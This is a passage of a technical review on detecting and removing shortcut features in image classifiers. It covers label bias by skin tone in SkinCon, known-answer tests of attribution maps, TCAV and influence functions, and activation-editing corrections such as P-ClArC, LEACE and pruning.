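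Concept-based tests assume that the concept labels are equally good for every group. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* for SkinCon, a set of 3,230 skin photographs labelled with 48 clinical concepts. Researchers use SkinCon to train concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts such as "plaque" and then use them to make a diagnosis.

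Li and colleagues removed near-duplicate pictures, then compared light and dark skin within the same disease. The odds that annotators had marked erythema (redness) were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If annotators marked it in half of the light-skin pictures of a disease, they would mark it in about 15% of the dark-skin pictures. They marked both darkened patches (odds ratio 6.2) and lightened patches (4.5) more often on dark skin. Papules and scale, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

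Erythema looks less red on dark skin and often appears violet, so annotators probably missed some of it. Li and colleagues could not confirm this from a second set of descriptions because they had too few pictures to compare. The differences in pigmentation may be partly real, since inflammation more often leaves dark patches on darker skin.

A model trained on these labels learned the pattern. Its odds ratio for erythema on new pictures was 0.25, although nobody had given it the patients' skin type. This undermines the usual way of finding bad labels, which is to flag the ones a trained model disagrees with. The ranges below cover three training runs.

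| Label | How often the method flagged it on dark skin, relative to light skin |
|---|---|
| Erythema marked present | 2.98–4.33 times |
| Erythema marked absent | 0.41–0.55 times |
| Darkened patches marked absent | 2.53–3.75 times |

Someone who trusted the flags would delete erythema labels from dark skin, where there are already few, and rarely add missing ones. They would not notice this from the overall flag rate, because the two opposite patterns for erythema partly cancel out. Li and colleagues also tested three error detectors on pictures whose captions mentioned erythema but whose labels did not. All three were worse at finding these likely omissions than a baseline that used only how often annotators mark erythema in each disease. The captions may favour this baseline somewhat, since dermatologists may mention redness because they expect it.

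In an audit that uses such labels, a model that misses erythema on dark skin will appear accurate if the labels miss it too. A CAV for erythema could also tilt towards light skin, just as the CAV for "female" tilted towards kitchens, so its TCAV score would partly measure the effect of skin tone. Choosing examples with the same skin tone would reduce that tilt but would not recover the missing labels. Li and colleagues recommend reporting label frequencies by skin tone within each disease and telling annotators how redness looks on dark skin. Having a second dermatologist label the same photograph may not be enough, because they could miss the same signs.

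## How reliably do concept explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

Poor labels can hide a problem even when an auditor tests the right concept. If the auditor has never thought of the cue, there are no labels for it, and an explanation can help only if something in it looks wrong. Researchers use known-answer tests to measure how often explanations reveal such cues. They plant a cue in the training images, confirm that the trained network relies on it, and then check whether an explanation reveals it. The second step is necessary because networks sometimes ignore a planted cue, as the dog classifier ignored the clock.

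### A tag, stripes and a blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on three tasks: estimating a child's age group from a hand X-ray (12,282 training images), grading arthritis in knee X-rays (5,778 training images), and recognising ten dog breeds. In each task, they added a cue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

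To confirm reliance, they took images that the network did not assign to that class, added the cue, and counted how often the answer changed to the class. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$, $c$ the cue and $j$ the class, this spurious score is

$$P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big) .$$

A network counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

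The researchers then tested three kinds of explanation: attribution maps, TCAV scores, and influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each one affects the network's error on a given test image. For known cues, they explained the decisions of networks that relied on the cue, using images that contained it, because an auditor who knows about a cue can examine such images. An auditor who doesn't know about the cue may only look at ordinary images, so for unknown cues they used images without the cue and checked whether the explanations differed between networks that relied on it and normal networks. Finally, they looked for false alarms by explaining normal networks' decisions on images with the cue.

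### False alarms from maps, missed cues with TCAV

The table shows how closely the attribution maps for tagged images resembled a map that highlights only the tag. A value of 1 means the maps are identical, and values above 0.75 count as high similarity. The first figure in each cell is for networks that relied on the tag, and the second is for normal networks.

| Attribution method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
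|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

An auditor who sees a highlighted tag can't conclude that the network uses it. The maps do highlight the tag when the network relies on it, as the first figures show, but the second figures are often almost as high. For dog breeds, gradient maps resembled the tag-only map slightly more when the network was normal than when it relied on the tag. With the blur, the error was the opposite, and the maps largely missed a shortcut that the network did use. Their similarity to the correct map was only 0.13 to 0.35, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

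On images without the tag, the maps from networks that relied on the tag and those from normal networks had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. The low values mean that the maps differed, but two normal networks with different starting weights might also produce different maps. An auditor also usually has only one network, so can't make this comparison.

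TCAV gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, its scores distinguished networks that relied on the cue from normal ones, and it did not wrongly indicate that normal networks used the cue. It missed the blur even when they supplied it as a concept. For hand X-rays, the researchers also tested concepts for the bones and joints that a radiologist would inspect. The scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between networks that relied on a planted cue and those that did not. A test with so few concepts could miss a small difference, but one would expect this result because TCAV tests each concept separately, and a network can rely on a tag while still responding to the wrist in the usual way.

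Influence functions could even make a faulty network look better. When the test image had a tag, more of the top-ranked training images had tags too, which helps someone who is looking for tags. But a common check of such rankings is whether the top images belong to the same class as the test image. Networks that relied on the tags did better on this check, so an auditor who used it without knowing about the shortcut would have trusted them more.

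### What 200 people recommended

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Only some knew that the classifier might rely on spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings, first for normal classifiers and then for classifiers that relied on a spurious cue.

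| Explanation shown | Participants not warned | Participants warned |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

Participants gave the faulty classifiers a median rating below the neutral midpoint of 3 only when they had been warned and saw TCAV scores. Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the classifiers. The explanations may still have had some effect, since unwarned participants rated the faulty classifiers 3 with any explanation and 4 without one. But a neutral rating would probably not stop anyone from using a classifier.

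These findings help explain why earlier results seemed to conflict. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), attribution maps reflected a spurious background that the researchers had planted, yet users' recommendations for the faulty model varied widely. This suggests that users can see a map that highlights the right region and still make the wrong decision about the model.

### Information that people don't notice

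In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to the similarity measures in the earlier study. They built artificial explanations of known quality and scored them with the same measures. For a known cue, a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 and random noise scored 0.965, so a high score did not mean that a heatmap was useful. The scores for heatmaps, concepts and training images are also in different units, so they cannot be compared.

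They instead replaced the human auditor with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 200 networks on simple computer-generated shapes, 100 that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. The classifier learned to tell which kind of network had produced an explanation, using explanations from 70 networks of each kind. The score is its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where 50% is chance.

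| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (shapes in a room) |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

Each range covers three cues: a small square, a stripe and random noise. On 3dshapes, the classifier performed almost perfectly even with heatmaps for images that did not contain the cue and belonged to other classes. People could see nothing unusual in these heatmaps. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about a shortcut, but in a form people don't perceive.

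This is a good reply to the claim that the explanations contain no such information, but it doesn't solve the auditor's problem. The classifier learned from examples from 140 networks, labelled by whether they relied on the cue used in the test. Nobody can prepare such examples for an unsuspected cue. A more relevant test would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on some cues and check whether it recognises networks that rely on others.

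The concept explanations did worst, partly because they contain only a few numbers. The method that produced them uses a network's activations to predict which concepts an image contains, so the result doesn't apply directly to TCAV. The explanations were most useful when the image contained the cue, which again gives an advantage to an auditor who knows which images to choose.

### Attribution methods on chest X-rays

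Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested whether other attribution methods do better on medical images. They trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in CheXpert and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the positive images. The test images carried the cue at the same rate, so accuracy rose with the strength of the shortcut and could not be used to detect it.

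Each method's score was the share of the cue's pixels that were among the 10% most highlighted pixels in the image. The test used only images for which adding or removing the cue changed the prediction, which ensured that the cue mattered. SHAP, which estimates the contribution of each image segment, did best among the methods that work on any network. It found tags very well but did poorly on lines, probably because a segment can cover a small tag completely but not a long thin line. Attri-Net, a network designed to base its predictions on its own attribution maps, gave the most balanced results.

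Guided Backpropagation highlighted the cues about equally whether or not the network relied on them. This is consistent with the false alarms in the earlier study, where it also scored highest for known cues. Its maps may reflect what is conspicuous in an image more than what the network uses. Earlier work found that methods of this type can be insensitive to the weights in a network's upper layers.

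The results for SHAP are more favourable than those of Adebayo and colleagues, who tested only gradient-based maps. But Sun and colleagues knew where the cue was and counted pixels there, and they did not test whether a person would notice it. With real shortcuts, even a correct map can be hard to interpret. *Mask of Truth* used SHAP on chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. Some maps highlighted pacemakers, which are easy to understand, while others highlighted areas near the image edge for no apparent reason. According to the same paper, SHAP may also miss scanner noise.

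### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Concept tests can also indicate a shortcut that does not exist. In the apron example, TCAV gave "female" a score of 1 because the women in the example pictures were more often in kitchens. Rane and colleagues argue that this kind of error comes from testing one concept at a time. Their method, ICON, analyzes all the available concepts together with the outcome, such as a diagnosis, and measures how much of a layer's variance each one explains.

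They put the activations in one table, $H$, and the concepts and outcome in another, $C$, with one row per image in each. After standardising the columns, they look for weights $u$ and $v$, each of length 1, that maximise

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\, Cv) .$$

The search finds a pattern in the activations, $Hu$, and the mixture of concepts that varies most closely with it, $Cv$. The method then subtracts each from its own table and repeats the search until a new pair adds very little.

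ICON then divides the variance of each pattern among the concepts. It ranks them by the size of their weights in $v$ and adds them one by one to a regression that predicts the pattern. Each concept gets credit only for variance that the concepts before it have not explained. If $I_k$ is the total credit of concept $k$ over all patterns, measured as a share of the layer's variance, and $U$ is the unexplained share, then

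$$\sum_k I_k + U = 1 .$$

Suppose an activation depends only on a patient's sex, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. Tested alone, income explains $0.6^2$, or 36%, of the activation's variance, and an auditor might report that the network uses income. ICON puts sex first because sex has the larger weight, and since sex explains all the variance, ICON attributes none to income.

This rule is a convention for reducing false positives. When two concepts share variance, the data cannot show which of them the network responds to, and ICON assigns the shared part to the one with the larger weight. ICON can also assign shared variance to the outcome, such as a diagnosis. If a shortcut almost always accompanies the diagnosis in the audit images, ICON could attribute the shortcut's effect to the diagnosis and miss the shortcut. An auditor should therefore use images in which the suspected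 cue and the outcome are only weakly correlated.

### A cue the network had never seen

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on skin-lesion classifiers, using the black microscope circle as the planted cue. They first audited a clean network, trained without any images containing the circle, on sets of images in which the correlation between circle and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. On every set, ICON assigned the circle less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. They also tested a linear probe, which is a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. The importance it assigned to the circle rose with the correlation and reached 12%. An auditor using the probe could have mistaken a correlation in the audit images for a shortcut in the network. The two TCAV-based methods also overstated the circle's importance.

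The researchers then trained networks with the circle on 10% to 90% of melanoma images. The circle's importance at the output rose to 43%, from close to zero for the clean network. ICON therefore doesn't simply give every cue a low score, which could have explained its low scores for the clean network. The 43% is the circle's share of the explained variance, not the share of diagnoses it decides. The most affected network's balanced accuracy (the mean accuracy over all classes) was only 7 percentage points higher when the test images had the circles than when they didn't.

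Comparing layers makes the result easier to interpret. The early layers of both the clean and the affected network encoded the circle, as expected for something visible in the image. The later layers of the clean network no longer encoded it, but the affected network still encoded it up to the output.

ICON also clearly identified sex as the concept that best explained the output of the network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans. Binge drinking itself explained almost nothing beyond what sex did. The probe also ranked several health-related concepts highly, so an auditor would not have known which to investigate. When the researchers trained a new network on data in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, where chance is 50%. Most of the first network's accuracy above chance therefore depended on the link between sex and binge drinking.

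In a network that predicts age from brain scans, the probe ranked employment status highest after age, while ICON gave it almost no importance. A statistical test found no significant link between employment status and the network's prediction after controlling for age and the other main candidates. The same test found small but significant links for the three concepts that ICON ranked highest after age.

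### Reading the unexplained share

The unexplained share is the closest thing ICON has to a warning about unlisted cues. If the concepts and the outcome explain only part of an output, something else must account for the rest, so a list of high-scoring concepts should not reassure the auditor.

A large share doesn't necessarily mean there is a shortcut, though. In the skin-lesion networks, the share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer, partly because hidden layers contain many details of the image that don't affect the diagnosis. At the output, it was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for a network trained with the circle on 40% of melanomas. An auditor who took the larger share as a sign of trouble would have suspected the clean network. The affected network's share was smaller partly because the researchers had put the circle on the list of concepts.

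ICON assumes that concepts add up linearly, so the unexplained share also includes any listed concept that the network represents nonlinearly. In the brain-age network, 22% of the output remained unexplained. This could reflect a shortcut missing from the concept list, ordinary prediction error, or the signs of accelerated ageing that researchers hope such networks will detect. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the share can show that something is missing, but not what it is.

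### When the control is wrong

All these tests assume that the researchers know the right answer. Rahman and colleagues found that this assumption can fail. They audited melanoma classifiers for features on dermatologists' seven-point checklist, using an image generator with one setting per feature. They moved each setting from 0 to 1 and recorded the change in a classifier's output. To check the audit, they trained control classifiers to detect one feature each. The audit would pass if each control's output changed most when they moved the setting for its feature.

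The researchers set a pass rule before the first run, and the audit failed it. The control for the blue-white veil responded much more strongly to the settings for blood vessels and pigmentation than to the setting for the veil. The researchers had trained this control to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil scores from the quarter with the lowest. But another model had supplied the scores, and nearly all were close to zero, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil scores but by 1.22 in blood vessel scores. The control had probably learned to recognise blood vessels, so the audit may have described it correctly.

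TCAV passed the same control, but its example images were chosen using the same veil scores and so had the same fault. An auditor who builds both a test and its control from the same labels can therefore find that the two agree without learning anything about the intended concept.

The researchers then built new controls from pairs of images that differed in one feature but were similar in the other six. The audit identified the target in all 16 of these control classifiers, and TCAV did so in 11. The 16 results are not independent, because the classifiers cover only four features, with four similar networks for each. The researchers also set the pass rule for these controls after the first failure. Controls based on a second model's labels gave 12 successes out of 12 for three of the features. The fourth, signs that the lesion had partly regressed, had too few image pairs to test.

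TCAV's result depends partly on where the researchers applied it. In two of the three network types, only averaging and a linear final layer came after the layer they examined. If $w$ is the class's weight vector in that final layer, the gradient of the class score points along $w$ for every image, so the sensitivity to a CAV $v$ is proportional to

$$S(x) \propto w \cdot v .$$

The image $x$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so either every image has a positive sensitivity or none does. The TCAV score can therefore only be 1 or 0 (unless the product is exactly zero). An auditor who sees a score of 1 at such a layer learns only the sign of one dot product, even if the score was computed from thousands of images. Earlier layers or pattern CAVs might have given better results.

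The matched controls are a weak test of how well a method handles correlated features, because matching removed most of the correlation. A simple regression of the classifier's output on the measured features also ranked the target first in all 16 cases, but correlation between features is the main cause of errors in such regressions. On the real melanoma classifiers, where the features occur together, the regression and the audit disagreed about which features mattered most.

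### Significant results from shuffled labels

Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. These classifiers could not have learned which features indicate melanoma, yet 13% of the tests on them showed a positive, statistically significant effect. Four of the 18 would have counted as pigmentation detectors under the rule for positive controls.

Such effects may be real rather than measurement errors. A network trained on meaningless labels still computes its output from the image, so the output may change when the lesion gets darker. A significance test on many images from one network can show that this change is real, but not that the network learned it from the diagnosis.

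The researchers therefore recommend comparing each effect with those in shuffled-label networks and putting them all on the same scale:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{\text{effect of the target} - \text{largest other effect}}{\text{standard deviation of the classifier's outputs on real images}} .$$

For pigment network and blood vessels, every matched control had a larger margin than every shuffled-label classifier, as did seven of the eight pigmentation controls. The margins for signs of regression were close to zero, so that concept's earlier passes were weak evidence. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the results, and 18 networks are enough for only a rough estimate of what happens by chance.

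The effect of pigmentation in real melanoma classifiers was about four times the average effect for shuffled labels. This supports the claim that the classifiers use pigmentation, or something the generator changes along with it. Readers can't make this comparison if an auditor reports only a significant p-value.

### Confirming a suspicion and finding a new cue

When an auditor suspects a particular cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise testing the class linked to that cue, using images that contain it. TCAV can then detect a visible tag, and ICON can help separate the cue from others that occur with it. Both methods can still be wrong, so testing the cue with counterfactual images is also worthwhile.

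An auditor who has no particular shortcut in mind cannot do any of this, and a clean result for twenty concepts applies only to those twenty. Generating the concepts automatically does not necessarily help. Adebayo and colleagues examined ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and uses groups of similar segments as concepts for TCAV. TCAV can then test a cue only if the segmentation isolates it. The segmentation isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

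Clustering attribution maps or internal units requires no list of concepts and has exposed cues that researchers had missed, such as the padding around aeroplane pictures. These examples don't show how often such a search succeeds. Researchers can calculate a detection rate for planted cues but not for natural shortcuts, because they don't know how many of those the search has missed.

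## Can a shortcut be removed from a trained network without retraining it?

When an audit confirms that a network relies on rulers, retraining it on better images is often impractical. Large networks are expensive to train, and hospitals and companies often use networks that someone else trained on data they have never seen. Several methods therefore edit the activations while the network runs, so that later layers no longer receive the signal for "ruler". The main difficulty is removing that signal without removing anything else.

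### Projecting out a direction

The simplest edit is a projection, which Anders and colleagues call projective class artifact compensation, or P-ClArC. Let $v$ be a CAV of length 1 for the artifact, and let $z$ be the average activation of images without it. For an image with activation $a$, we look for the closest point $p$ that is level with the clean average along $v$:

$$\min_p \lVert p-a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot(p-z)=0 .$$

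The shortest way there runs along $v$, so $p = a-\lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$. Putting this into the constraint gives $\lambda = v\cdot(a-z)$, and the corrected activation is

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^\top(a-z) .$$

Suppose a layer has one unit for the lesion and one for the ruler, with $a=(3,2)$ and $z=(1,0)$. If the CAV is $(0,1)$, the result is $(3,0)$, which removes the ruler signal and leaves the lesion unit at 3. If the CAV is slightly wrong, say $(0.6,0.8)$, then $v\cdot(a-z)=2.8$ and the result is $(1.32,-0.24)$, which also removes more than half of the lesion signal. The same CAV changes images without a ruler, moving one at $(5,0)$ to $(3.56,-1.92)$ even though it needed no correction.

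In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) point out that P-ClArC assumes every other concept is perpendicular to $v$. If that were true, clean images would not vary along $v$. They found that clean skin images varied considerably along the CAV for reflections. Some of the images with the highest values showed pale skin or white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

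The CAVs were often inaccurate. The researchers pasted artifacts onto images and compared each CAV with the resulting change in activations. In a ResNet18, a pattern CAV for reflections had a cosine of 0.62 with the true change when they fitted it to pairs of images with and without the pasted artifact, and 0.47 when they fitted it to ordinary images from the collection. In an EfficientNet-B0, a CAV for band-aids fitted to ordinary images had a cosine of −0.08 with the true change, so it was almost perpendicular to the concept it was supposed to represent.

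### Erasing a concept in rounds

One projection may leave traces of the artifact along other directions. Iterative nullspace projection, a method developed for text, trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and repeats both steps on what is left until linear classifiers do no better than chance.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows how this can go wrong even when the concept has its own, perfectly informative units. In an example with four images, written as (lesion value, ruler value), the two with rulers are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,3)$, and the two without are at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-3)$. The ruler value alone separates the two groups with a margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest images) of 1, while weights in the direction $(1,1)$ separate them with a margin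 of 1.41. Standard training favours the wider margin, so it produces the weights that mix lesion and ruler.

Projecting out $(1,1)$ moves the images to $(0,0)$, $(-2,2)$, $(0,0)$ and $(2,-2)$. The first and third have lost their lesion value, but the second and fourth still differ in their ruler value. A second round would remove the one remaining dimension and therefore all the remaining information.

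Kumar and colleagues prove that the first round damages the task features whenever they predict the concept for the images closest to the boundary. In their experiments on text classifiers, the damage grew with the correlation between concept and label, until the classifiers were guessing at random. After the projection, classifiers that had never used the concept either started using it or became less accurate. A drop in accuracy after this kind of removal is therefore poor evidence that the network depended on the concept.

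### What "linearly erased" guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replace the rounds with a single formula. They call a concept linearly guarded if no linear predictor can use the activations to do better than always giving the same answer. They prove that this holds exactly when images with the concept and images without it have the same average activation. Part of the reason is that a linear score's average over a group equals the score of the group's average activation, so when the two groups have equal average activations, every linear score has the same average in both.

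LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest change that equalises the averages. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations, and $\delta$ their covariance with the concept label. For a concept that is either present or absent, and an invertible $\Sigma$, the formula reduces to

$$r(a) = a - \delta\;\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta} .$$

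Here $\delta$ points along the pattern CAV, and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ gives the weights of a least-squares linear classifier. LEACE thus uses classifier weights to measure how much of the concept an image contains and removes that amount along the pattern CAV.

The earlier two-unit layer shows why LEACE is better than plain projection. Its activations were $(t+e,\,e)$, where $t$ marked a band-aid and $e$ was the brightness. LEACE measures the band-aid with the weights $(1,-1)$, which give exactly $t$, and subtracts $t-\bar t$ along $(1,0)$, where $\bar t$ is the average of $t$. This leaves $(\bar t+e,\,e)$, so both units still contain the brightness. Even with the correct CAV $(1,0)$, P-ClArC would set the first unit to the same value for every image, deleting its brightness information.

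LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than iterative nullspace projection. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from a language model's activations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360, and a classifier could still recover some of the information.

The guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the formula, and only for linear predictors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to image vectors from four networks, using 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. On new photographs, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC of only 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The layers after an edit in a deep network are also nonlinear, so they may still be able to use a linearly erased concept.

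Training a new final layer can also undo part of the benefit. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. The gap between the sexes in how often the classifier recognised a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 after they refitted the classifier to the erased representations.

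### When the cue and the diagnosis go together

Erasure is hardest when the cue is strongly correlated with the label, as shortcuts usually are. A study by He and colleagues examined this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. Of the images with a chest drain, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the others. The study aimed to keep patients' treatment private when hospitals share image vectors, but the same difficulty arises when correcting shortcuts.

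Suppose a linear score is higher by $d$, on average, for patients with a pneumothorax than for patients without one, whether or not they have a drain. Let $m_1$ be the average score of healthy lungs with a drain and $m_0$ that of healthy lungs without. LEACE forces the averages of all images with and without drains to be equal:

$$m_1 + 0.88\,d = m_0 + 0.11\,d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_1 = m_0 - 0.77\,d .$$

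A patient with both a pneumothorax and a drain then scores $m_1+d = m_0+0.23\,d$, barely more than a healthy patient without a drain.

He and colleagues measured the same effect in a linear classifier trained on vectors from a chest X-ray network. After LEACE, its AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.731 for pneumothorax, and from about 0.95 to 0.61 for distinguishing treated cases from healthy patients without drains. Its AUC also fell from 0.886 to 0.808 for untreated cases, which a network that relies on drains is most likely to miss. A small neural network's AUC fell by only 0.021, which suggests that most of the diagnostic information remained in nonlinear form.

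A classifier could also still detect the drain among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the edit. He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear predictors. If the cue and the label are correlated, no edit can equalise the averages both overall and within each diagnosis without destroying the linear signal for the diagnosis.

Their alternative equalises the averages only within each diagnosis. The linear classifier then reached 0.865 overall and 0.854 for untreated cases, and the drain was about as detectable as after LEACE. This also seems the better target for correcting a shortcut, because the aim is to prevent two patients with the same condition from getting different scores. However, it requires labels for both the diagnosis and the cue, and the fitting data contained only about 100 drains without a pneumothorax.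 The alternative had no advantage for weakly correlated attributes.

### Correcting only some images

Leaving most images uncorrected also limits unintended harm. Bareeva and colleagues run the network once, then apply P-ClArC only if a condition holds. The condition can be that the network predicts a class linked to the artifact, that a linear classifier detects the artifact in the activations, or that both are true. SpuFix, the correction for ImageNet networks, similarly changed only the score of the affected class. Limiting the correction to certain classes protects others for which the concept is valid. For example, correcting for the stripes on hurdles in pictures of horses should not affect zebras, for which stripes are a valid feature.

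The researchers first tested the method on computer-generated pictures of birds from ten classes. Half of the training pictures of one class contained up to ten background objects. Projecting out the directions for all ten objects lowered a ResNet18's accuracy on clean pictures from 93.3% to 3.6%, because those directions overlapped with the ones for the birds. Applying the correction only to pictures that the network assigned to the affected class kept accuracy at 93.3%. However, this test could not show whether the shortcut was gone, because the objects appeared only with the class they predicted, and accuracy on pictures with objects was therefore 100% both before and after the correction.

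In a second experiment, the researchers put a green box into a third of the training pictures of one bird and labeled those pictures as another bird. The table shows accuracy on clean pictures, then on pictures with the box.

| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% / 12.1% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 99.4% / 6.1% |
| All pictures | 40.1% / 100% | 59.9% / 0% | 91.6% / 3.0% |
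| If the second bird is predicted | 40.1% / 100% | 98.8% / 27.3% | 99.4% / 6.1% |
| If a box is detected | 97.6% / 97.0% | 95.2% / 3.0% | 99.4% / 3.0% |

Correcting pictures in which a box was detected worked well in the ResNet18. In the other two networks, the conditional versions protected clean pictures but did not remove the effect of the box. Attribution maps would have hidden this failure, because in VGG16 the share of relevance on the box fell from 22.7% to 11.3% under the class condition while accuracy on pictures with the box did not change.

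The 100% for the ResNet18 is also misleading. Its figures are what we would expect if the corrected network classified every picture as the first bird, which was the right answer for all the pictures with a box.

Bareeva and colleagues corrected for band-aids, skin markers and reflections in the ISIC2019 skin images. They measured accuracy on clean images and on a test set with a reflection pasted onto every image.

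| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% / 50.1% | 79.5% / 20.1% | 85.3% / 57.9% |
| All images | 61.0% / 45.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 51.5% / 51.7% |
| If a linked class is predicted | 83.3% / 59.5% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% |
| If the artifact is detected | 83.0% / 46.2% | 79.2% / 27.6% | 83.5% / 59.8% |
| Both conditions | 83.0% / 50.3% | 79.2% / 27.4% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

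The conditional versions kept accuracy on clean images close to the original in most cases, but none came near that level on images with reflections. In the ResNet18, requiring both conditions barely changed the reflection's effect. Bareeva and colleagues attribute this partly to the condition sometimes failing to trigger the correction. They also note that suppressing one direction may not be enough, and that the projection can still damage valid features in the images it does correct.

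Correcting every image did more harm than the table shows. EfficientNet-B0 kept an accuracy of 51.5% on clean images, but its F1 score, which weights all eight diagnoses equally, fell from 82.0% to 8.5%, the score of a network that gives every image the most common diagnosis.

P-ClArC's main attraction is that it takes little computation, which is why Delzer and Bender included it in their comparison of corrections. But like the other methods described so far, it needs examples of the artifact, so someone must find the artifact first.

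### Pruning what clean images do not use

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, try to remove shortcuts that nobody has found. They assume that the user has a small set of images without the artifact, on which the network's predictions and explanations all look right. Their method weakens whatever these images hardly activate. It multiplies each unit's activation by

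$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda} ,$$

where the average is over the clean images and $\lambda$ sets the strength. With $\lambda=1$, a unit whose squared activation averages 9 keeps 90% of its output, while one that averages 0.01 keeps about 1%.

One unit can respond to both a watermark and something useful, so a second version applies the same rule to the principal components of the clean activations instead of single units. The researchers chose the $\lambda$ that pruned most strongly while lowering accuracy on held-out clean images by no more than 5%. They could not tune $\lambda$ on the artifact because the method assumes the artifact is unknown.

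They tested both versions with up to 700 clean images per class, then pasted the artifact onto every test image:

- For handwritten digits, a small mark in the corner lowered the original network's accuracy by about 30 points. Pruning almost eliminated the difference between marked and clean digits, with a small loss on clean ones.
- For skin lesions with coloured patches, the version with principal components was the only method to raise accuracy on patched images by more than 10 points, but the patches still had an effect. Retraining on the same clean images hardly helped, so the absence of patches from new training data was not enough to make the network forget them.
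- For mountain bikes, where the cue was a grey frame around the picture, no method improved on the original network.

Pruning only reduces the network's sensitivity, so unlike retraining, it cannot introduce a new shortcut. But it weakens valid features that happen to be missing from the clean images, such as a rare sign of melanoma, just as it weakens an artifact such as a patch. Consistent with this concern, Linhardt and colleagues found that accuracy on clean images tended to fall when they had fewer images to work with.

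If the units responsible for a shortcut are already known, a more direct option is to switch them off, as Achtibat and colleagues did with the filters for a watermark. In a transformer such as CLIP's image encoder, one can similarly take an attention head, a component that moves information between image patches, and replace its output with the average over many images. Either edit also removes anything else that the unit or head represents.

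### Removing a feature of a sparse autoencoder

Ablating a feature of a sparse autoencoder can be more selective. For feature $k$, one subtracts its contribution and lets the rest of the network run:

$$a(x) \leftarrow a(x) - s_k(x)\,d_k .$$

The edit changes nothing when the coefficient $s_k(x)$ is zero. If the feature responds only to the artifact, the edit therefore affects only inputs that contain the artifact, without needing a separate detector. It does not remove any trace of the artifact in other features or in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

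Such a feature may also be a product of one training run of the autoencoder rather than a property of the network. In each of three settings, Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points. Li sampled 640 features per setting, paired each with the feature closest to it in direction in each of the other four autoencoders, and ablated the two separately. A pair passed if both ablations changed the network's output similarly, meaning that the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from ablating the sampled feature.

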